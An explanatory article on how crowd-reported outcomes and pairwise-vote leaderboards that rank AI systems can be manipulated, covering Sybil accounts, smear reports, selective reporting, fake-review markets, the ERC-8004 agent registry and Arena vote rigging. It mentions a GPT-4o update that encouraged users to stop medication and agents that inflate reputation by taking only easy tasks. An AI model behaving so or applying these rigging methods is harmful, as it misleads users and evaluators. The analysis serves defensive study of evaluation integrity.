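# Can crowd-reported outcomes rank AI systems when reporters have reason to lie?

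## What outcome reports are and who gains by falsifying them

An outcome report is a statement by a user, client or deployer about how an AI system did on a real task. For example, a customer might report whether a coding assistant repaired a program. With enough of these reports, anyone can rank the systems without a central test, much as online marketplaces rank sellers by buyers' ratings. But deployers, the people or firms that offer or run the systems, have a reason to lie because they gain when their systems rank higher. They can write reports themselves or pay others to write them. Computer scientists have studied this problem in online shops, file-sharing networks and recommendation sites since the early 2000s. AI systems complicate it because software agents now do some of the rating as well as the work.

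### From a task to a ranking

An AI system attempts a task, and the client, or a program acting for the client, observes the result and files a report. An aggregation rule, the formula that turns many reports into a score or rank, combines that report with all the others. Users choose systems based on the resulting ranking, and their choices affect who earns money. Error or deceit can enter at any of these steps and pull the ranking away from the ground truth, which is what really happened on the tasks, where someone can establish it independently of the reports.

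In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru judge a reputation system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future interactions. A rule can add up its inputs correctly and still fail this standard by sending users to the worse system.

One example of an outcome report is client feedback in Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a draft standard that lets AI agents find and hire each other through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The feedback consists of a score from 0 to 100, two optional tags, and an optional link to a file that can describe the task and include a proof of payment. The registry can return the number of reports and their average score, but it leaves more sophisticated aggregation to others. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a fuller record, with fields for the task,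 the outcome, the method of checking and how hard that method is to fool. The extra fields matter because a score of 100 on its own could reflect an expert's review or no checking at all.

### Why do without a central tester?

Outcome reports are appealing partly because users run into problems testers never thought of. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Users complained online that the model had begun to validate conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not spotted the problem beforehand, and withdrew the update about a week later. Collecting reports from many people also reveals problems confined to a small group. Doctors first noticed a handful of cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of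 a national database of individual reports showed that the risk fell mainly on younger men.

Those systems collect complaints, which aren't enough to rank AI systems. Forty complaints about an AI system that did fifty tasks suggest a much higher failure rate than forty about one that did fifty thousand. So whoever runs a ranking has to collect reports of successes as well as failures, or get the number of tasks from another source. Collecting success reports gives deployers a second kind of report to fake.

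The other attraction is that there is no gatekeeper. A company that collects reports on its own product has the best information and the power to fix what it finds, but Dai and colleagues point out that it can also ignore the findings or keep them quiet. Digital signatures prove who wrote a report, but as Chishti and colleagues note, they cannot stop the operator of the log from deleting reports it dislikes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that central registries of agents and their past performance are "unlikely to scale". They prefer decentralized markets in which agents bid for work and carry signed credentials from earlier clients.

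Hoffman and colleagues observe that a central authority is simpler and gives outsiders less room for manipulation, and that eBay could audit its own reputation data. Without a central authority, no one is responsible for removing false reports.

### A worked example

Suppose two systems, A and B, have 200 honest reports each. A succeeded on 160 tasks (80%) and B on 170 (85%). The aggregation rule is the success rate, so B ranks first. Suppose also that overtaking B would bring A's deployer $10,000 in extra business. This is an outside incentive, which means a gain from the published result, separate from anything the deployer might earn for reporting.

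How many reports does A's deployer have to tamper with? It depends heavily on the method.

| Method | Reports affected | A's rate | B's rate | Cost per report at which the gain is used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent successes for A | 67 | 85.02% | 85.00% | $149 |
| Flip A's real failures to successes | 11 | 85.5% | 85.0% | $909 |
| Withhold A's real failures | 12 | 85.1% | 85.0% | $833 |
| Invent failures for B | 13 | 80.0% | 79.8% | $769 |

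A trails by ten successes. Changing one of A's failures to a success closes the gap by one, so ten changes produce a tie and an eleventh puts A ahead. Inventing a success helps A much less, because it also adds to A's total number of reports. Measured against B's 85% success rate, each invented success gains A only 0.15 of a success, so A needs 67 of them to pull ahead (10 / 0.15 = 66.7). Measured against A's 80% rate, each invented failure for B sets B back by 0.80 of a success, so 13 are enough to put A ahead (10 / 0.80 = 12.5).

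If two systems have *n* reports each and success rates *a* and *b*, with *b* the higher, the deployer of the weaker system can take the lead by inventing more than *n*(*b* − *a*)/(1 − *b*) successes for its own system or more than *n*(*b* − *a*)/*a* failures for its rival. These numbers are about equal when both systems succeed about half the time, but as the systems get better, inventing failures takes far fewer reports than inventing successes. At 98% against 99%, with 200 reports each, the weaker system needs 201 invented successes to get ahead, but only three invented failures against its rival. A success-rate ranking of good systems is therefore very easy to attack with false failure reports, however carefully the reports are counted.

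### How deployers can misreport

Anyone who invents reports needs accounts to file them under. Where accounts are easy to open, one party can create dozens of Sybil identities, which are accounts that look independent but have the same owner. The Ethereum draft tries to limit this by requiring the agent under review to sign an authorization for each client who may give feedback. Its security notes state that Sybil attacks remain possible. For example, A's deployer can authorize its own 67 accounts. The rule protects B somewhat better, since a stranger can no longer report failures against B without first being a client.

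A rival can do somewhat better by becoming a client, which may be cheap. Tomašev and colleagues describe "reputation sabotage", in which a client submits valid tasks to a competitor and then falsely reports failures. If B charges $20 a task, thirteen purchases cost $260, against a gain of $10,000. The lie is also hard to expose because the payment record will show a real purchase.

One response is to accept no negative reports. Hoffman and colleagues note that this makes smears impossible but leaves honest users no way to report a participant that is falsely promoting itself. In the example, it also makes false promotion easier. When only successes count, A has 160 and B has 170, so A needs 11 invented successes to pass B instead of 67.

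Unless the deployer files the reports itself, anyone who wants to flip a real report has to influence the person who wrote it, for example with a refund or a bribe. The people who are supposed to check reports may also collude. Chishti and colleagues worry that agents and verifiers could coordinate false approvals, and propose assigning verifiers at random. Two deployers can also agree to praise each other's systems or to criticize a third deployer's.

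Colluders need not lie every time. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) examines a mechanism that gives each reporter a reputation, raises it for each valid report and lowers it by the same amount for each false one. A reporter who files one valid report for every two false ones can keep a positive reputation indefinitely. At that ratio, seven true reports would be enough to keep a colluder's reputation positive despite the thirteen false ones against B. Even if a false report lowers reputation by three times as much as a valid one raises it, a reporter who lies half the time still settles at a reputation above zero. Only penalties that grow with each further lie steadily lower such a reporter's reputation.

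### When every report is true

Somebody able to redo the task could catch invented and flipped reports, because they are false. Selective reporting can't be caught this way, because the reports that get published are true. In the table, A's deployer moves A ahead of B by withholding twelve failures, and the remaining 188 reports are all accurate. The authorization rule in the Ethereum draft makes this easier, since a deployer can keep a demanding client's verdict from being published by refusing to sign for that client. A missing failure is not suspicious in itself, because ordinary users also skip reporting when it is a nuisance, and Dai and colleagues cite evidence that different groups report different problems at different rates.

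Selection can also work on whole systems. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this on Chatbot Arena, a prominent public leaderboard for language models, where a few providers could test several variants privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If the running example had 27 identical copies of A, each with a true success rate of 80% and 200 honest reports, the highest-scoring copy would on average show about 171 successes by luck alone, which is enough to beat B.

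Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose A succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, and its current 80% comes from an even mix of the two. If more than three quarters of its tasks are easy, its expected rate exceeds 85%. Recording the type of task would expose this, provided that someone other than A decides which tasks count as easy.

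In source manipulation, the most awkward case, the rated party changes what honest observers see, so their true reports mislead. A's deployer might work out which accounts tend to file reports and give them a slower, more expensive and more capable version of the system, while everyone else gets the ordinary one. If eleven tasks that would have failed now succeed, A has 171 successes in 200 truthful reports. Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues (2025) built the first formal model of source manipulation in *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure*. They compare it to a job candidate misleading the people who write the references.

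Their central result is that a mechanism can make honesty strictly the best policy if and only if different levels of quality always produce different distributions of observations, whatever the manipulation. If two levels can produce the same distribution, the information that determines the payments is the same in both cases, so a source of one quality does just as well by claiming the other.

Milionis and colleagues extend this to self-dealing, in which one party is secretly both the system under review and some of its reviewers. No mechanism of this kind works unless the signals of the remaining, independent observers are enough to identify the truth. Even then, the result assumes a list of which observers to exclude, which an open registry doesn't have. They conclude that self-dealing has to be handled from outside the mechanism, by restricting who may join or by trusting somebody, and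 a decentralized ranking was supposed to avoid both.

### Three tests of survival

The most obvious test of a defence is whether manipulation costs more than it gains. The attack cost is the least an attacker must spend to move a system to a chosen rank. If an identity check raises the cost of each false report to $150, inventing 67 successes costs $10,050, which is more than the $10,000 gain. But inventing 13 failures against B costs $1,950, so the attack cost is at most that much and the defence fails. Even if inventing successes were the only possible attack, the defence would fail if the gain were $100,000 instead of $10,000, and the ranking's designer usually has to guess the gain.

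The damage from an attack should therefore stay bounded whatever the attacker's motives. Resnick and Sami made this their primary objective in a 2008 letter, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, reasoning that attackers lose interest once the damage they can do is limited. This reasoning is somewhat weaker for rankings, because a small, bounded error in the score can still cause a large error in rank when two systems are close. Suppose all accounts without a track record together count for at most five reports per system. Thirteen thousand invented failures then lower B only to 170 out of 205, or 82.9%, and B stays ahead. But if A had started with 169 successes, the same five counted failures would have put A first and earned the whole $10,000.

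A defence against false reports must also let enough honest information through. Resnick and Sami note that a system which discards all ratings is perfectly secure but useless. Less extreme defences can easily discard too much as well. If two AI systems have true success rates of 80% and 85%, and each receives 200 honest reports, the weaker system will tie or lead about one time in ten by chance. If reporters must provide such strict proof that only 20 honest reports per system get through, that rises to about four times in ten, even with no attacker. Most of the discarded honest reports are likely to come from new and occasional reporters, because they have no record to show. These reporters include many of the people whose unexpected complaints were a reason for collecting reports from the public.

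## Fake reports on consumer sites and in AI agent registries

Most of the field evidence on false reports comes from hotels, restaurants and online sellers, which have been caught faking customer reviews since the early 2000s. The evidence is hard to gather because a competent fake looks like an honest review. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) recounts how a fault on Amazon's Canadian site in February 2004 revealed who had written its book reviews, and a number of the reviewers were the books' own authors and publishers. Such accidents are rare, so researchers have otherwise had to infer faking from patterns across thousands of reviews, or visit the places where sellers buy fake ones. Since January 2026 there has also been a public registry of ratings for AI agents, where a false report costs far less than on any shopping site.

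### Who fakes reviews

Mayzlin and colleagues compared reviews of the same 2,931 US hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia in October 2011. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night through the site in the previous six months, so a fake review there required a card payment and left a name on record. Hotels averaged 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but this difference alone is little evidence of fake reviews, because TripAdvisor's users may just be harder to please. The researchers therefore asked whether the gap between the sites was wider for hotels with more to gain from faking reviews.

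Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner has seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimate that a hotel next to one of these independents has six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbor. The average hotel had 37 five-star reviews on TripAdvisor and 30 with one or two stars, so each effect is about a fifth of the typical count. Guests can rarely tell who owns a hotel, which weakens the main alternative explanation, that TripAdvisor users like small owners more than Expedia users do. The estimates are differences between groups of hotels, so they leave out any faking that all the groups do equally.

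Small owners probably cheat more because they have less to lose. A fake review helps only one of a large owner's hotels, but getting caught can hurt all of them. When TripAdvisor learned that an executive at an Irish hotel had solicited positive reviews, it put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels under the same management. By the same logic, an AI company with many products under one name risks more by faking reports than a deployer who can abandon an account and open another.

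Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, studied Yelp, using reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as a proxy for fakes. Filtered reviews were more common for restaurants that were independent, had low ratings or had more close competitors. This method counts honest reviews that the filter rejects as fakes and misses fakes that get past it. But the hotel study, which didn't rely on a filter, also found more faking by independents and among close competitors, so that part of the result looks fairly solid.

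The link between fake reviews and low ratings is less certain. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit paid reviewers, and followed about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting between October 2019 and June 2020. As with the hotels, almost none belonged to a well-known brand. But the products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw them, against 4.2 for competing products, and only 94 were in their first month on sale. Earlier campaigns may have inflated those ratings, but looking for fraud only among new or badly rated products would probably still miss a lot of it.

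### What a bought review costs and earns

Sellers in the Facebook groups usually offered a full refund in return for a five-star review. About 15% of products also came with a cash commission, averaging $6.24. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make and has no commission, the seller pays about $27.40 for the refund, including sales tax and PayPal's fee, and receives $23 from Amazon after its 8% cut. Including the $15 production cost, one fake review costs the seller about $19.40. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the seller breaks even if the review brings in about 2.4 extra sales.

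More generally, let *m* be the product's margin as a share of its price, *t* the sales tax rate, *f* PayPal's fee and *c* Amazon's commission. He and colleagues calculate that a seller breaks even on a fake review after (1 − *m* + *t* + *f* + *c*)/(*m* − *c*) extra sales. This number depends mainly on the margin and not on the price itself. If the $25 product cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1 extra sales instead of 2.4. So if two products sell at the same price, fake reviews are more profitable for the one that costs less to make, which is often the worse one. Software also costs little to supply. At a 90% margin and the same fees, one extra sale would cover the cost of three fake reviews.

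Smearing a rival costs more per review because the attacker pays the rival's full price and gets none of it back. The rival's other competitors also share the benefit. He and colleagues therefore expect few fake negative reviews on Amazon, whereas Mayzlin and colleagues found them on TripAdvisor, where posting was free. A smear can still cost less overall if it needs fewer fake reviews. At the $25 product's prices, the 67 invented successes in the earlier worked example would cost about $1,300 and the 13 invented failures about $360.

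Bought reviews work for a while. In the two weeks after recruiting began, a product's new ratings rose by about 0.11 stars compared with those of competing products, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled at its peak. Average sales rose from around 16 units a week to roughly 20. Sellers were also cutting prices and buying more advertising at the time, so these figures alone don't show that the reviews caused the increase in sales. To test this, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews en masse. Their control group was products that had bought reviews just before the deletions, which were otherwise similar but never got the usual boost. The comparison showed that fake reviews raise sales.

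The rating boost faded within two to four weeks. After sellers stopped buying reviews, sales fell, one-star reviews became more common, and average ratings ended up lower than before the campaign. This suggests the sellers were mostly hiding poor products rather than helping good ones get started. But the products' position in Amazon's search results had barely slipped two months after the campaign ended. When a high position brings sales and sales help maintain that position, a ranking can keep rewarding fake reports after the boost to ratings has gone.

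Amazon found many of the fakes, but usually after the sellers had finished their campaigns. It deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, on average more than 100 days after they appeared, while the average campaign lasted 23 days and the median six. Proof of purchase didn't help identify the fakes either. The recruited reviewers really bought the product, so their reviews carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label, as did 98% of the reviews that Amazon deleted and 96% of those it left up. The hotel study's method would also fail on Amazon, because it depends on paying customers being mostly honest.

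### The American rule against fake reviews

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, and reviews by insiders who hide their connection to the company, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Early Reviews Are In* (2026) notes that the rule also bars a company from passing off a website it controls as an independent source of reviews or rankings, and from suppressing reviews because they are negative. The rule covers reviews of goods and services, which presumably include paid AI services.

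The FTC can go straight to federal court (National Law Review, *Seeing Stars*, 2026) and seek up to $53,088 per violation (KJK, *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement*, 2026). If each of A's 67 invented successes counted as a violation at the maximum penalty, even a 0.3% chance of paying the fine would make the expected fine larger than the $10,000 gain.

By late December 2025, the FTC had rarely enforced its rule against fake reviews. It had alleged a violation in one case, against a company called Growth Cave, and that case was mainly about false earnings claims, according to DLA Piper (2025). On December 22, the agency sent warning letters to ten companies it didn't name. KJK reports that the letters objected to practices such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, but made no formal finding against anyone. For comparison, He and colleagues counted about 23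 active Facebook groups on a typical day in 2020, with an average of 568 requests for fake reviews in each. That is roughly 13,000 requests a day, although some sellers posted in several groups.

Reviews also featured in larger FTC cases in 2026. In October a federal court halted the operations of Digital Forensics Corporation, which the agency accuses of defrauding sextortion victims and using deceptive reviews, Newsroom America reported. In November the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that included suppressing negative reviews, according to the same outlet. Both cases involve several other allegations, so neither shows the penalty for a fake review alone. The FTC also has to identify the offender, which is much harder when the reviewers are anonymous accounts on a blockchain.

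### A registry where almost anyone can rate an agent

The ERC-8004 contracts, the programs that run the agent registry, went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two other blockchains with lower fees. The live version has looser rules than the draft described earlier. Any account can rate any agent without the agent's authorization, a deposit or an earlier transaction, and the score can be almost any number. The only rule against self-rating blocks an agent's registered owner and operators from rating it. An owner can get around this by opening a new account, sending it a little money for fees and rating from there.

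The registry still stores a score, its number of decimal places, two tags, and a marker showing whether the client has withdrawn the report. The linked file about the task and payment remains optional, and the contracts don't check it. Withdrawn reports stay on the record. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), by Yulin Liu, reports that early clients didn't withdraw any.

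The registry averages ratings only from clients the user specifies, because its designers warn against averaging everyone's ratings. They expected other developers to build services that identify trustworthy reviewers, and planned a separate registry for independent checks of agents' work.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no working system for judging reviewers on the three chains, and no live registry of independent checks. Their paper, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, uses every registration and report on those chains up to May 13, 2026, along with linked files, transaction fees and payments. The table gives their main figures.

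| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with at least one report | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reports | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reports with no declared evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's average past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
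| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reports left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Many of the rated agents don't seem to do anything. When the researchers checked the registration files, only about 8,000 agents on Base listed a service of any kind, yet 28,592 had ratings. So at least 20,000 of the rated agents listed no service at the time of the check.

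### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet to be trusted, and conclude that the registry meets none of them.

Averaging reports first requires that the scores measure the same thing on the same scale, and on ERC-8004 they often don't. Reviewers on Base used the score field to record revenue in dollars, with values up to about 5,000. On Ethereum, some clients who tagged a report "review" seem to have rated out of five and others out of 100. The researchers also found essentially no correlation between the BNB Smart Chain and Base scores of 159 agents rated on both. That could be because reviewers were answering different questions as much as because they were dishonest, but either way scores from the two chains aren't interchangeable.

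The second condition is robustness, meaning that a few false reports can't move the score very far. The average fails this condition because its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of false reports that can move it to any value an attacker chooses, is effectively zero. For example, the most-rated agent had 1,552 reports averaging 99.9, and one more report with a score of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

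Capping scores at 100 would prevent that, but not ordinary ballot-stuffing. The earlier formula for invented successes applies here too, and most agents have so few reports that very few fake ones are needed. An agent with four reports averaging 85 needs only two reports of 100 to reach 90. For tags that appear to use a 0–100 scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each chain needed only one such report.

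The third condition is that each report reflects a real interaction. Hardly any reports came with evidence of one, as the table shows, and *AgentValve* (2026), a later paper on payments between AI agents, cites this finding as a reason not to rely on the registry's ratings directly. Reviewers may have paid for the service without attaching a receipt, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents there normally use. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the reports. The rest may still have used the agents they rated, because some agents may be free or take payment in other ways, but nobody can tell these reviewers apart from people who made everything up.

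The last condition is that manipulation costs more than it earns. The median cost of getting an agent past 90 was the fee for one report, about a quarter of a cent on Base. At that price, A's deployer could report all 67 invented successes for 18 cents. A fake review of a $25 Amazon product costs roughly 7,000 times as much as one of these reports, mostly because someone has to buy the product.

But very little money was at stake. Among agents on Base with payments that the researchers could trace, the median had received 70 cents in total and the mean was $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of an attack, but an attacker who captured all of it would still have only 70 cents. These totals are too low for some agents, because the researchers left out payments through shared accounts and through escrow, where a third party holds the money until the work is done. They also didn't test whether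 a better score brings an agent more customers, which He and colleagues did test for Amazon. So the study shows that manipulation is nearly free, but not that it is profitable yet.

### How good is the evidence of Sybil identities?

A new blockchain account is empty, so someone must send it money for the fee before its owner can file a report. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funds to the account that sent them, then traced that account's first funds, and so on. They flagged reviewers who shared a source, including across chains.

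The idea has a parallel on Amazon, where sellers who want fake reviews have to buy them from a fairly small pool of people, so their products share an unusual number of reviewers. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews* says this clustering identifies the products with high accuracy. The researcher's team could check its method against products whose sellers it had seen recruiting reviewers on Facebook. Xiong and colleagues had no list of known cheats to check against, so nobody knows how often their flag is wrong.

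The tracing rule could be wrong quite often. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, and an exchange may pay thousands of customers from the same few accounts. The rule ignores funds that come from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, but as stated it makes no exception for exchanges, so two strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange would look like one person. Platforms that set up accounts for their users could cause the same problem. Nookplot, for example, registered 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred almost all of them to separate addresses. If it also sent those addresses their first funds, any that later rated an agent would be flagged together.

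The flag can also miss real Sybil identities. Somebody who funds each account from a different exchange or through a smart contract would escape it. The clearest case in the study involved a smart contract, and the researchers found it by tracing the contract's funding separately. One operator on Base used the contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction.

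Other groups clearly have one controller but may not be trying to promote anyone. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 reports about 312 agents, around three quarters of all reports on that chain. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70, which looks more like an automated test or a script filling the registry with data than advertising. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reports, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if they were self-promotion, but raised it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base.

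The flagged shares are therefore best read as a rough measure of how many reviewers may not be independent, not how many lied. The real number of Sybil identities could be lower or higher. Lack of independence is a serious problem for a ranking even if every report is sincere, because 20 accounts with one controller shouldn't count as 20 clients.

### When deleting suspect reports leaves no ranking

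Deleting the flagged reports would leave 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base with no reports to rank them by.

The number of reports per agent and the share from flagged reviewers explain most of this. Agents on Base had an average of 4.3 reports each, and 92.6% of the reports came from flagged reviewers. If every agent had the average number of reports and the flagged ones were spread at random, about 72% of agents would lose all their reports. The same calculation gives 77% for BNB Smart Chain and 17% for Ethereum, close to the real figures of 77.9% and 15.8%. The real figure for Base is higher than calculated, at 86.8%, as one would expect if many of its agents have only one or two reports. At Base's rate of flagging, an agent would need about 39 reports to have a 95% chance of keeping at least one.

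One surviving report is also a weak basis for a ranking. Amazon can delete 43% of a product's reviews and still have some left, because the products in that study had a median of 45 reviews and real customers kept adding more. Deleting fake reports works when enough honest ones remain, but the agent registries mostly don't have enough yet.

After removing suspect reports, whoever runs the ranking has to decide what to do with agents that have no reports left. Leaving these agents out punishes honest newcomers whose few clients happened to use the same exchange, and favors agents that already have a large following. Keeping the suspect reports lets whoever wrote them determine the ranking. Showing the agents as unrated is the most honest choice, but if nearly nine in ten agents are unrated, users will have to choose some other way.

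Xiong and colleagues recommend fixing the registry as well as cleaning up its data. They suggest a standard test for whether an agent is live, so that placeholders can't collect reputations, and a fixed scale for each tag. They would replace the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which ignores extreme scores, and limit how much any one reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. These changes are sensible and should be easy to make, but they would do little to protect an agent with only four reports. Five false reports would be enough to control its median, and at Base's prices they would cost less than two cents in total.

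Two other recommendations would make false reports more expensive. Reviewers could put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes their report, or the registry could give more weight to clients who have paid more. The registry could also require each report to point to a verifiable interaction, such as a completed payment. Applied strictly to the existing data, that rule would have removed even more reports than the Sybil filter did. Only 669 reports on Base included a standard payment reference, and for 668 of them the money went to the same shared escrow account, so the payment alone doesn't show which agent the client hired. A seller can also refund a real purchase, as the Amazon market shows.

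For this reason, Xiong and colleagues suggest starting with a softer version, in which the registry accepts every report but counts those with and without evidence separately. They also propose limiting the influence of Sybil identities instead of deleting them. The registry would group reviewers by funding source or verified identity, cap each group's influence, and extend the ban on self-rating to every account in the owner's group. *AgentValve* similarly limits fake accounts by how much trust honest agents extend to them. A cap does less harm than deletion when the registry groups reviewers wrongly, because strangers who share an exchange would lose only some of their influence. It would also leave most agents with at least some rating. Xiong and colleagues haven't built or tested their proposals, and an attacker who knows the rule can look for more funding sources.

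## How pairwise voting leaderboards are manipulated

Arena, the best-known public leaderboard for AI models, has tens of millions of reports and a company in charge of them, whereas the agent registries have few reports and nobody to remove the false ones. A visitor to Arena types a prompt, the site picks two models to answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. A deployer's friends therefore can't look up its model and give it a perfect score, as they could on a blockchain registry. But researchers have found several ways to push a model up this kind of ranking, some of which don't involve false votes.

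Arena began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. It became a company in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). It had collected 50 million votes by January 2026, according to LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. By mid-year it had more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million visitors a month, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, Yang Liang (2026) reported in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*. Much of its business is selling detailed evaluations to AI labs and other companies, so some of the firms it ranks are also its customers.

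### From votes to scores

Ranking models by how often they win would favor any model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that infers the strength of each competitor from the results of pairwise contests. Every model gets a score, and the gap between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

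Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time. Arena computes the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Only the gaps between scores affect the predicted win rates, so Arena fixes the score of one reference model and measures the others relative to it.

The rating gaps near the top are small. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), Hays, Li and colleagues note that Arena's first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. By the formula, that is a lead of about 56 points, or an average of roughly three points per place. A model three points ahead of another wins 50.4% of their contests, so a small shift in the votes can reverse their order.

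### Why a vote between B and C can raise A

Suppose voters compare each pair of three models, A, B and C, 100 times. A and B split 50–50, A beats C 60–40, and B beats C 62–38. The Bradley-Terry formula puts B first, about five points ahead of A.

An attacker can move A above B without voting on A. Suppose A and B are level in their direct contests, so their order depends on how well each does against C. A has won 60% of its contests against C, and B has won 62 of 100. When shown B and C, the attacker votes for C. After four such votes, B has won 62 of 104, or 59.6%, and A leads B by about one rating point.

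The attacker could get the same result with three false votes for A over B or six for A over C. The earlier formula for invented reports gives the four votes against B and the six for A over C.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to an old problem in elections. When every pair of models meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula orders them by their average win rate. This amounts to a Borda count, in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Voters can help their favorite by ranking its main rival last, even if they think other candidates are worse. Political scientists have documented such tactics in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count in some elections.

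### Rigging with false votes

To vote this way, the attacker has to know which models wrote the answers. Hiding the models' names gives limited protection. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, could recognize a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time, and two later studies also found ways to get around the anonymity. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, looked for ways to raise a model's ranking using votes on other models, and Fleisig and colleagues added attacks that use prompts and extra models. All three groups worked offline on copies of real voting data.

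| Study | Votes in the data | What the attacker adds | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | 696 votes | 1 (second to first) |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | 3,127 votes | 4 (fifth to first) |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 votes | about 10 on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | up to 10,000 votes | up to 20 |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | up to 10,000 honest votes on chosen prompts | up to 15 |
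| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | 10 models | up to 15 |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | 10 models and up to 10,000 chosen prompts | up to 45 |

The vote counts in the first two rows leave out most of the comparisons an attacker has to go through. Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model seems to be in the pair. With 129 models in the data, that happens about once in 65 comparisons. The 3,127 votes that took a model from fifth to first required 206,000 comparisons, and the 696 votes required 45,000. Low-ranked models were easier to move because they had fewer votes. The lowest-ranked model rose four places with 381 false votes.

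Min and colleagues tested an attack that votes in every comparison instead of waiting for the target model to appear. With 20,000 votes, this raised the target about ten places on average, compared with about four for an attacker who waited. Even when the simulation never showed the target, voting on other models raised it five or six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the gain by at most one place. Min and colleagues report that a few hundred false votes can be enough to raise a model's rank, whereas an attacker who waits needs at least 10,000 comparisons to gain a single place.

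The larger jumps in the Fleisig study took 10,000 false votes on top of 100,000 real ones, so one vote in eleven was the attacker's. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of real votes. They put Arena's main text leaderboard at over five million votes, where the same small gain would take up to 100,000 false ones. Arena's code and search leaderboards are about the size of the test data, so their vote volume protects them much less.

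None of these studies documents a rigging campaign on the live site, so the figures in the table describe what an attack could do under favorable assumptions, not what anyone has done. In an early 2025 note to the Huang and Nasr paper, Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempts. This is only weak evidence that there were none, since a patient attacker with many accounts could look much like a crowd of ordinary users.

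### Honest votes on chosen prompts

An attacker can also vote honestly but skew the ranking by choosing the questions. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, someone who asks for every answer in Hungarian and always picks the better one will tend to vote for that model without having to recognize it. This resembles the agent that accepts only easy tasks, except that a supporter of the model picks the tasks.

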